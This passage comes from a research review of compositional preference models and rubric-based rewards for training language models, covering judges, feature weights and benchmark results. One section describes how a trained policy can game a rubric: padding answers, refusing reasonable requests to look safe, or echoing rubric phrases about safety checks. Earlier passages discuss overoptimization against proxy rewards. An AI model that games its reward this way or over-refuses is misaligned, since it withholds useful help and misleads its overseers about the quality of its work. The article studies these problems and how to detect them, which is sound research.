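Go and colleagues also compared their models with two published preference models, one for each dataset, trained by other developers on larger and more varied data. This time the published model picked the best response from each set of candidates. All the models gave higher scores as the number of candidates increased, and the compositional models' scores stayed closer to the published model's. The researchers took this as a sign that the compositional models would do better on new data. That inference is reasonable if the published model is the better guide to quality, which is less certain on SHP, given the win rates below.

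The overoptimization test followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with the published models as the gold models and best-of-n sampling against each proxy. The gap between proxy and gold scores grew for every method, but it opened later and grew more slowly for the compositional models.

They measured this with a rank correlation between the average proxy score and the average gold score as n increased. It is 1 if the two always rise together and about 0 if they are unrelated. On HH-RLHF, it was 0.997 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, 0.926 with Flan-T5 and 0.665 for the ordinary model. On SHP, it was 0.981, 0.928 and 0.057, so selecting harder for the ordinary model's score did not reliably raise the gold score.

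The figures for GPT-3.5 look better than they should because its test was easier. It involved choosing the best of 16 responses, which moves the output by about 1.8 on the divergence measure introduced earlier, compared with 4.5 for the best of 256. The Flan-T5 comparison is fair and clearly favours the compositional model. But the researchers did not use any of the models to train a policy. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further and produce kinds of responses that never appear among 256 ordinary samples, so it is unclear how well a model with 14 weights would score them.

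### Win rates, and who judged them

To measure quality, the researchers had each preference model choose the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared the chosen response with one drawn at random from the same set. A preference model that chose at random would win half the time. The table shows the share of wins, with standard errors in brackets where the researchers ran ten trials.

| Preference model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
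|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 as judge | 0.742 (0.034) | 0.580 (0.045) |
| Ordinary, based on Flan-T5 | 0.588 (0.030) | 0.564 (0.037) |
| Published model trained on more data | 0.829 (0.050) | 0.619 (0.060) |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same base model. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model leads by 0.154, more than three times the combined standard error. On SHP, its lead of 0.016 is well within the stated errors, so that result shows no advantage. The GPT-3.5 version has the highest figure on SHP, but that figure comes from a single trial. If that trial used the same 100 prompts as the other experiments, chance alone could easily move the result by five percentage points either way.

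Go and colleagues acknowledge that a language model evaluated the responses instead of people. They chose Claude 2 because it had played no part in rating the features, which avoids the risk that GPT-3.5 would favour its own judgements. But they prompted Claude to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each response. These correspond to four of the 13 features, including the three with the largest GPT-3.5 weights. The compositional models therefore selected for nearly the same qualities that Claude was rating, while the ordinary model had to learn what mattered from human choices. This could explain part of the gap on HH-RLHF.

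The last row of the table shows that an ordinary preference model with enough data did about as well as the best compositional model on HH-RLHF. The results support using hand-picked features when human labels are scarce, but give little reason to expect an advantage when labels are plentiful.

### Do the separate features help?

One of the 13 features is helpfulness, which is close to an overall judgement of quality. In response to a reviewer, Go and colleagues tested the Flan-T5 version with that feature alone, then added others in order of importance.

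| Number of features | Win rate on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness) | 0.707 (0.030) |
| 3 | 0.715 (0.024) |
| 6 | 0.754 (0.038) |
| 10 | 0.735 (0.037) |
| 14 | 0.742 (0.034) |

Helpfulness alone scores well above the ordinary model's 0.588, and adding the other 13 features gains only another 0.035, about the size of the standard error. With one feature, the size of its weight has no effect on which response scores higher, so human labels contribute only the knowledge that more helpful is better. About three-quarters of the advantage over the ordinary model therefore comes from asking a language model for a rating, as Lee and colleagues did with direct scoring, and the separate features and their fitted weights account for at most the rest.

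Even that remainder may come from breaking ties rather than from capturing human preferences better. Whole-number ratings of 16 responses must produce ties, which a sum of 14 scores will usually break. Lee and colleagues' probability weighting would also break them, using a single feature. Comparing the sum with a helpfulness score weighted this way would have tested more fairly whether splitting the judgement helps.

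The choice of judge matters more than the exact wording of the questions. When the researchers replaced Flan-T5-XL with smaller versions, down to 80 million parameters, the win rate and the match with the published preference model both fell steadily. When they used descriptions paraphrased by GPT-3.5, the win rate was 0.717, not significantly different from the original 0.742.

### Reading the weights

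A developer can inspect 14 weights much more easily than 3 billion parameters. But the weights for HH-RLHF depended heavily on the judge, so they can't simply be read as a list of what people value.

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
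| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

The order of the 14 features has a rank correlation of only about 0.27 between the two judges, although Go and colleagues describe it as generally consistent, with a few exceptions. Detail and factuality keep their ranks, but attention to context goes from tenth to first and readability from fourth to last. The human choices came from the same dataset for both judges, so these differences must come from the judges' ratings.

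Overlap between features explains much of this. The ratings mostly rise and fall together, and when two features carry the same information, different ways of dividing the weight between them fit the data equally well. If helpfulness and relevance always received identical scores, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same predictions as 0.2 and 0.2. The negative weight on readability means that among responses with equal scores on everything else, including ease of understanding, people slightly more often chose the one that Flan-T5 had rated less readable, not that people dislike readable answers.

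The feature scores are more useful for monitoring how selection changes the responses. The researchers found that as the number of candidates increased, scores for detail and attention to context rose much more than those for readability. A developer who saw detail rising while readability stayed flat could intervene before users complained about dense answers. With an ordinary preference model, the developer would see only that the overall score had risen.

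### What a weighted sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, a strength on one feature can always make up for a weakness on another, at a fixed rate. With the GPT-3.5 weights, falling from 10 to 1 on factuality lowers a response's score by about 0.48. Each extra point for detail raises it by about 0.12, so roughly four points of detail make up for a completely false answer. Most people would say that detail is valuable only if it is true, and that a detailed falsehood is worse than a vague one. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it adds the same amount for detail however factual the response is.

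The weights are also the same for every prompt. People care more about factuality in an answer about medicine doses than in a limerick, but the fitted weight has to be a compromise between the two.

Developers could add products of features to capture such interactions. Multiplying detail by factuality, for example, would give a term that lets detail count for more in accurate answers. With 14 features there are 91 possible pairs, so including them all would raise the number of weights from 14 to 105. The model would then need more labels to fit reliably and could overfit more easily. Letting the weights vary with the prompt adds still more parameters, and a model made flexible enough in this way becomes an ordinary preference model.

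Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, combined the two approaches on HH-RLHF. Their model adds four measured features (length, toxicity, whether the response is a refusal, and similarity to the prompt) to an ordinary neural score, and lets the effect of each feature depend on the text. The best version matched the human choice in 83 percent of pairs, compared with 72 percent for the text alone. Each feature differed little between chosen and rejected responses, and Oprea and Bâra conclude that the combinations matter more than the separate features.

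That may be right, but their experiment does not isolate the effect, because it compared models with and without the features but never tested the features without the interaction terms. Adding toxicity alone raised accuracy by six points, a surprisingly large gain given that nearly all the responses had toxicity scores close to zero. The result justifies testing interactions in compositional models, but it is weak evidence of how much they would help.

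### Tests with stronger judges

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of this work with better models. It used GPT-4 to rate the original 14 features, as a baseline for a method that finds features automatically. The fitted model agreed with held-out human choices 68.9 percent of the time on HH-RLHF and 65.9 percent on SHP. In the best-of-n test, the responses it selected won 81 percent of comparisons on HH-RLHF, the same as with GPT-3.5, but only 56.2 percent on SHP, compared with 67.2 percent earlier. The earlier SHP result came from a single trial and was probably lucky, since a stronger judge might have been expected to beat it, although the evaluators also differed. GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses in the new test, so closely related models rated the features and graded the results.

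Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *JudgeProfile*, using 21 judges with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, 87 features and 17 datasets. Each judge picked which of two responses had more of a given feature, rather than rating each response. The researchers asked for each comparison in both orders and discarded the answer if it changed. They then fitted a logistic regression to each dataset's own labels, most of which came from people.

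The baseline was the same judge's overall choice between the two responses, so the experiment tests whether fitted weights improve on asking the judge which response is better. Averaged over the 21 judges, accuracy rose from 60.2 to 63.5 percent on HH-RLHF and from 58.1 to 66.9 percent on SHP. Across all 17 datasets, it rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. One dataset inflates that average because its preferred response was always the plainer of the two, a pattern the regression could learn. Without that dataset, the average gain is 4.0 points.

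The strongest judge, Kimi K3, gained 4.1 points on the 11 preference datasets, close to the average of 5.0. A more capable judge can score a response's qualities more accurately and still not weigh them as a particular group of people does. Kimi K3's gain is better evidence for fitted weights than the small improvement over helpfulness alone that Go and colleagues found.

The gains did not extend to every task. On JudgeBench, a test that includes questions with correct answers, average accuracy fell from 73.2 to 70.9 percent, and Kimi K3's fell from 93.5 to 80.5. When a judge can work out which answer is correct, correctness should override differences in style or detail, but a weighted sum still includes those differences. The dataset also had only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, so some of the loss may be due to overfitting. Weak judges often improved on the same test, presumably because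 their overall choices were already poor.

Breaking a judgement into parts can do harm in other ways too. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that checked whether a reference text supported an answer as a whole with judges that split the answer into pieces. On one set of questions, the whole-answer judges were between 7 and 16 percentage points more accurate, and most of the gap came from partly supported answers. The other judges split answers by content instead of rating separate qualities, and nobody fitted weights to the results, so the comparison bears only indirectly on compositional models. Still, it is evidence against assuming that smaller questions are always easier for a judge to answer well.

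### Few weights or a fine-tuned model

For four of the judges, Cao and colleagues also compared the weighted sum with fine-tuning, which adjusts the judge itself to predict the labels. With 256 labels from each dataset, the weighted sum was more accurate for all four, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. With all the training labels, typically about 2,100 per dataset, fine-tuning was more accurate for three of the four, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The researchers ran each fine-tuning condition only once, but the pattern is what one would expect, because a model with few parameters can be fitted well with a few hundred labels and then stops improving, while a more flexible model keeps improving with more labels.

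In a separate test on three datasets, accuracy levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. This supports the earlier figure of about 500 pairs, and it is stronger evidence because the test measured accuracy rather than consistency. A developer with a few hundred human comparisons should probably fit weights to a judge's feature scores, and one with several thousand should try fine-tuning as well.

The number of features can also stay small. Using only the six features with the largest weights lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points compared with using all 87. But the researchers needed the full set of labels to find those six, so a developer with 200 labels would have to choose features by judgement, as Go and colleagues did.

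### Where judges agree and where people differ

The method relies on language models to describe responses correctly and on people to decide which features matter most. Cao and colleagues found some support for this division. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which had more of a given feature 85.9 percent of the time. That figure counts only cases where each judge gave the same answer when the order of the responses was switched, about a fifth of the total. With a single reading from each judge, agreement fell to 69.5 percent.

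Agreement was also lower on some of the features that matter most. Among pairs of judges that preferred different responses, agreement was 91.5 percent on harmfulness but 64.2 percent on factual accuracy and 66.0 percent on whether the final answer was correct. Judges can easily see which response is longer or more specific, but assessing factuality takes knowledge they may not have. Factuality had the third-largest weight with both judges that Go and colleagues used.

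People's priorities also depend on the setting. Longer responses tended to win in one of the 17 datasets and lose in another, so weights fitted to one set of labels may be wrong for another. In a study by Cao and colleagues, seven people compared two answers about choosing a stand mixer. They agreed completely on the three features they were asked to judge but split evenly on which answer was better. More accurate feature scores would not resolve that disagreement, and a single set of weights can only average their preferences.

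## Letting language models propose the features and write rubrics

Go and colleagues chose their 13 features by hand and described this as a limitation of their method. Language models can propose the features instead. They can also write a separate list for each prompt, which people could hardly do for a training set of 20,000 prompts. In both cases the model helps determine what counts as a good response.

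### Features that explain human choices

One approach is to look for features that explain existing human labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), Findeis and colleagues have a language model read labelled pairs and suggest principles behind the choices, such as a preference for concise answers. They merge similar suggestions, have a model apply each remaining principle to the pairs, and keep the principles that best reproduce the human choices. They then test the resulting short constitution by measuring how often a model that follows it makes the same choices as the annotators.

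Movva and colleagues (2025) also use human-labelled datasets, but they look for features in a model's numerical representation of the text. They find recurring patterns in that representation, have a language model describe each one, and test which ones predict the human choices.

Both methods need human labels first, so they help to explain preference data more than they reduce the need for it. They can find features that nobody would list as merits, such as length or flattery, which a developer may want to identify and exclude. However, a feature that predicts people's choices may not be the reason for them. If people prefer detailed answers and detailed answers are longer, length will also predict their choices.

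### Features from a model's reasons

Features can also come from the reasons a language model gives for preferring one option to another, so no human labels are needed to find them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) sampled pairs of options and asked a model for reasons to choose each one. The model then condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. These included privacy and social harmony for moral dilemmas, and conciseness, structure and emotional resonance for chatbot responses.

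The language model next compares pairs of options on one named dimension at a time, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these comparisons into a score for each option. A separate model has already converted the text of every option into 4,096 numbers. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in this space that best matches the scores. To predict a person's choices, the researchers need to estimate only 10 weights, one per direction, instead of 4,096.

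The researchers used human choices to test the discovered directions. In one study people made 20 choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and in another they chose between films. The researchers predicted each choice from the same person's other choices. For the roughly 150 people in each study who saw only the options, the discovered directions predicted choices more accurately than 10 random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

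Random directions are an easy baseline because they discard most of the information in the text. Principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which the options vary most, is a harder baseline. The named directions beat it on dilemmas and performed about equally well on films. Naming the directions therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it let people read and correct what the model had inferred about them. When participants could confirm or remove these inferences, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points on dilemmas but not on films, although the film group clearly preferred the corrected descriptions of their tastes.

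The method looks weakest on chatbot responses. The 15 dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with 15 to 17 percent in the other domains, and they overlapped more. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test these dimensions on people. Dimensions can capture little of the variation and still predict preferences well, but so far we have no evidence that these do.

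Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, treat a model's reasons as noisy data. A language model compares many pairs of texts and says how they differ, and a second call groups its remarks into shared features. The researchers then fit a statistical model with two parts. If two texts differ by $\Delta$ on feature $k$, the chance that the language model mentions the feature is

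$$\sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta) + \gamma_k\big)$$

and, once it has mentioned the feature, the chance that it calls the first text the stronger one is $\sigma(\Delta + \beta)$. The term $\log(2\cosh\Delta)$ is a smooth version of the size of the difference, $\gamma_k$ measures how readily the model brings up the feature, and $\beta$ is its position bias. With $\gamma_k = -2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the model mentions the feature for 21 percent of equal pairs. If the first text is ahead by 2, it mentions the feature half the time, and then names the right text in 90 percent of cases. Silence therefore counts as evidence that two texts are similar. Features whose scores remain too uncertain are dropped.

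To test this, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 job application letters with 16 known features. Their full method recovered all 16 and cost $3.45. GPT-5.4, given all the letters at once, found 13. The simplest version of this alternative cost 26 cents, and increasing the spending on its scoring to match the cost of the full method did not uncover the other three features.

They also applied it to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task was to predict which of two replies had persuaded the poster. They used the forum's labels to fit the weights and to test the predictions on 800 held-out pairs, but not to find the features.

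| Basis for the prediction | Features | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features from earlier research | 3,205 | 63.8 |
| Features discovered from comparisons | 29 | 62.6 |
| The most reliable of these | 16 | 62.1 |
| Features GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing any debates | 16 | 61.3 |
| Features GPT-5.4 proposed after reading a sample | 42 | 59.9 |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3 |
| A language model's direct guess | none | 56.9 |

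Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the table does not show that elaborate discovery beats asking a model for a plausible list. The features that GPT-5.4 proposed without data came within 1.4 points of the discovered ones, and reply length alone did nearly as well. The discovered features beat the direct guess by a larger margin, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that weights fitted to human choices improve on a judge's overall verdict. On this evidence, it is safer for developers to let a model choose the features than to let it set the weights.

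Finding features without labels carries the opposite risk to finding them in human choices, because the list can omit reasons people actually use. A language model proposes only the features that it detects and classes as respectable reasons.

### A rubric for a single prompt

A list of features that covers a whole dataset has to be general. A rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge checks a response against, can be specific when it applies to only one prompt. For example, the judge can check whether an answer about medicine recommends the right dose, instead of rating the answer for factuality.

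Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a checklist into a reward with a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks response $y$ as meeting criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 for rubrics of any length.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. A language model wrote seven criteria for this prompt and labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall.

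The table shortens the criteria and uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign to the labels. The two responses are invented. Response A works through the calculation and recommends all 780 units. Response B says only to give about 150 units over four hours because faster correction is risky.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
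| Recommends about 150 over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not ignore the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Response A scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, and response B scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49, so the dangerous answer wins. Response A gets credit for the same calculation under several criteria, and a dangerous dose doesn't disqualify a response. The result also depends on small decisions by the judge. The full wording of the criterion about steps also mentions the adjusted dose, so a strict judge could fail response A on that criterion, which would lower its score to 0.38 and reverse the order.

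In the compositional models of Go and colleagues, human choices set the weights. Here the researchers picked a weight for each of four labels, such as "essential", and a language model chose the label for each criterion. They could not have fitted a separate weight for every criterion, because a criterion about bicarbonate appears in only one prompt and there would be almost no human choices to fit its weight to. The four labels recur across prompts, so a developer could fit their weights to a few hundred human comparisons. That would show how much people care about essential criteria in general, but not whether the model was right to call a particular criterion essential.

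### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics, averaging 7.5 criteria each, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The models were given a reference answer to each prompt. The researchers then used the rubrics to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy produced 16 responses, GPT-4o mini scored them against the rubric, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

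The researchers compared the weighted sum with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave the best results overall, and the researchers describe fixed weights as brittle. A judge that considers all the criteria together can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but developers can no longer see how it arrived at the reward.

Policies trained this way scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, than policies trained on a direct rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 percent (both figures are relative). The HealthBench figure probably overstates the benefit, because GPT-4o mini judged responses with rubrics in both training and testing. Using the same judge can't inflate scores on multiple-choice questions,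 so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the answers improved.

A further experiment trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. It shows what the rubrics contribute.

| Training signal | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Direct rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
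| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics written by a model did about as well as rubrics written by physicians, so people may not have to write the criteria themselves. But showing the judge a reference answer helped almost exactly as much as giving it a rubric that a model had written without seeing a reference answer. Much of a good rubric's value seems to come from the information it gives the judge about the right answer, which experts supplied here. A better model can supply part of that information. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained policy scored 34.2 percent.

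The researchers also tried using the same list of general criteria, equally weighted, for every prompt. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required. This is evidence against using a single list of features, as Go and colleagues do, though fitted weights might have narrowed the gap.

The assigned weights seem to have contributed little. Training with the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2 percent, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9, so covering more aspects of an answer mattered more than ranking them.

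### Criteria that miss differences or repeat each other

A plausible rubric can make a judge worse. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o chose the right response 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9 percent of the time, worse than chance, with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone. This may be because the criteria were too general. If both responses meet every criterion, they get the same total and the rubric cannot separate them.

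Recursive Rubric Decomposition looks for criteria that distinguish responses from one another. It begins with a rubric based on the prompt and eight sample responses. Whenever more than two of the samples meet a criterion, a language model breaks it into narrower ones. A criterion such as "explains the diagnosis" might become several about particular symptoms. The model also discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, when the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20.

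Some criteria may reward worse responses. Ideally, human choices would reveal which ones do. Shen and colleagues instead discard any criterion that favours the responses of a small model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. This requires no human labels, but it assumes that the stronger model's response is better on every criterion. If people preferred the small model's shorter answers, the filter would discard the criterion that captured this preference.

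The last step deals with overlapping criteria, which count the same merit more than once. Let $\mu$ hold the strength with which each criterion favours the better response, and let $\Sigma$ describe how the errors of the criteria vary together. Under some assumptions about those errors, the chance of choosing the wrong response with weights $w$ is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

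so a larger fraction means a safer verdict. Take three equally informative criteria with $\mu$ and error variance both equal to 1, and suppose that the errors of two of them have a correlation of 0.9. With equal weights the fraction is 9/4.8, or 1.88. Deleting one of the overlapping pair raises it to 4/2, or 2, even though this throws away a little evidence.

At this stage, the researchers keep all the criteria but give less weight to those that overlap. They set the weights to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In the example, the overlapping criteria get about 0.73 each and the independent one gets 1, which also brings the fraction to 2. They estimate the correlations from unlabelled responses, so this step needs no human choices either. But without labels, it is hard to tell whether criteria agree because they repeat each other or because they both track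 quality, so the method may also lower the weights of criteria that agree because they track quality.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench and on a set of 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

| Method | JudgeBench (%) | Human choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Rubric from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
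| Decomposed rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Decomposed rubric, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Decomposed rubric, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

On the human choices, ordinary rubrics did worse than no rubric, even when the model had seen sample responses. Most of the improvement comes from decomposing and filtering the criteria. Adjusting the weights for overlap between criteria adds 2.5 points over weighting them equally. This test uses only 350 pairs from JudgeBench, so the differences between the last three rows on that benchmark could be due to chance.

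The large gain on JudgeBench also depends on which model wrote the sample responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote half of them, and accuracy fell from 73.3 to 62.3 percent when GPT-4o wrote them all. Gemini's responses may have contained facts or solutions that GPT-4o would have missed, and the judge without a rubric was not given those responses. The 6.7-point gain from GPT-4o's own samples is therefore a better estimate of what the method adds to a judge without help from another model.

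Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics to train two small policies. Rewards rose by up to 160 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for earlier kinds of rubric, but these percentages are hard to interpret because each policy was trained on a different rubric. More usefully, the policies also scored highest of the methods compared on two outside benchmarks, one of them a difficult part of HealthBench.

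### Treating a rubric as an exam

Equal totals can hide different patterns of success. *Rubric Response Theory*, the method that Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrows a solution from educational testing. Each criterion $j$ works like an exam question, with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. A response of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

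$$\Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic one. A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it keeps learning from the judge's verdicts as the policy improves. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on a response, allowing for a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

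Suppose three criteria are worth equal points and have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1. One response meets the two easier criteria, and another meets the easiest and the hardest. Both would get two-thirds of the points. With a standard normal prior, the estimated quality is 0.34 for the first response and 0.37 for the second. In GRPO, even a small difference determines which of two otherwise tied responses the policy moves towards.

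The points in an ordinary rubric reflect somebody's view of how much each criterion should matter, whereas weights based on difficulty and discrimination depend on how the policy's responses perform. If nearly all responses give a safe dose and few mention a rare side effect, mentioning the side effect can count for more than giving a safe dose. The method also assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality, so it suits a rubric about medical accuracy better than one that requires an answer to be both brief and complete.

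Yazdani and colleagues trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on four datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Before training, the policy's responses met 71.0 percent of the criteria on average. Training on ordinary weighted sums raised this to 73.4 percent, and the new method raised it to 75.1 percent. With two other policies, the two methods scored about the same. Each result comes from one training run. The judge also decided which criteria were met in the test, so the scores cannot tell us whether people would prefer the responses.

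The evidence that the method reduces judge calls is stronger. Once it has estimated a response's quality, it can pick the unjudged criterion whose verdict would be most informative. Training with half of the criteria judged this way gave an average score within 0.1 points of ordinary training, which judges every criterion, and cut judging time by about half. Overlapping criteria remain a weakness because the method assumes that verdicts are unrelated once quality is known. Criteria with similar wording tended to pass or fail together more often than they would under this assumption.

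### Small judges for many criteria

Rubrics multiply a judge's work. If each prompt has 16 responses and 7.5 criteria, checking every criterion separately takes 120 verdicts. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether much smaller models could do the judging, in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Small models often answer unreliably when asked whether a response meets a criterion, but their internal activations can still contain that information. Xie and colleagues left a model unchanged and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the verdict from the activations at the last word of the input. GPT-4o supplied the training data, 3,766 verdicts on 500 responses, for $2.43.

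They then used probes of several sizes to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on the science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. The baseline judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. GPT-4o scored the final policies. The table shows agreement on a fixed set of responses, measured by macro-F1. This score gives passes and failures equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect match.

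| Judge during training | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced the best policy. The larger judge needed 10.7 times as much judging time, but total training took only 1.26 times as long, because judging ran in parallel and other steps also took time.

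The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to predict the verdicts of GPT-4o, which also graded the policies. The baseline judge had no such training. A blind comparison by members of the research team confirmed that training helped, as they preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 prompts. They did not compare it with the policy from the larger judge, so only GPT-4o's verdicts support its lead of 0.643 to 0.594.

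The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed with GPT-4o most often but trained the worst policy, so a developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have chosen the wrong one. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the highest possible reward, which left GRPO with little difference in reward to learn from.

### Meeting the wording and missing the point

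During training, a policy has thousands of chances to learn what a judge will accept. In the bicarbonate example, it could learn to state both doses, show the calculation and add a sentence about overcorrection in every answer. Such a response might pass all seven criteria and still leave a doctor unsure which dose to give.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes three ways in which a policy can exploit a rubric. It can write long answers with little substance to appear complete, sacrifice one criterion for another (for example, by refusing reasonable requests in order to look safe), or repeat words from the rubric, such as a claim to have checked for safety. Shan and Shao present this as a synthesis of earlier work, not as an established finding. Overoptimization is well documented, but it is still unclear how often policies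 exploit rubrics in these ways.

They suggest looking for gaps between rubric scores and human preferences, checking whether the policy did the work described in its responses, and rescoring responses with a differently worded rubric. They also propose rescoring a fixed set of responses at intervals to see whether a criterion's meaning has drifted. This last test would detect a change in the judge but miss a policy that had learned to exploit an unchanged judge, because the fixed responses would keep their old scores. New human comparisons could reveal such a policy.

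Rubrics can list expected faults as pitfalls to guard against them, but this had no measurable effect in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. Policies scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench with or without the pitfalls. The researchers suspect that a language model cannot easily predict how a policy will go wrong, and that doing so takes human intuition and expertise.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Crome*, a method that is meant to make a preference model resistant to faults nobody has foreseen. A language model first names the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. A preference model trained on these pairs learns to respond to the named attributes.

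It must also learn to ignore everything else. For this, the method takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Two explanations of photosynthesis are equally useless to someone asking about tax, so they should get equal scores, even if one is longer or better formatted. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores, training on such a pair minimizes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

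which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. The developer does not need to know in advance which irrelevant features the preference model might otherwise reward.

A Bradley–Terry preference model built on a 9-billion-parameter model and trained this way chose correctly on 85.5 percent of RewardBench, a standard test of preference models. An ordinary one reached 79.1 percent, and an earlier method for improving robustness reached 83.5 percent. The gain came mainly from questions about safety. On the hardest chat comparisons, the new method scored 65.8 percent, below the earlier method's 69.2 percent.

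Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version that reads both responses together. They changed its inputs in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing them or adding an irrelevant comment. This version beat the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy was still about 20 percent lower than on the original RewardBench. The earlier method's accuracy dropped about 22 percent, so most of the sensitivity remained.

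The word "causal" also overstates what the method can establish. The language model lists the attributes that matter, and the training pairs teach the preference model to follow that list. If readers of a long technical answer value clear formatting but the list omits it, Crome may teach the preference model to ignore formatting. Researchers could detect this mistake only by collecting those readers' own choices between answers.

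## Generating response pairs whose better member is known in advance

Developers can generate two responses in different ways, chosen so that one should be better than the other. They then label the pair by how each response was produced, so they don't need a judge or a rubric to compare the finished responses.

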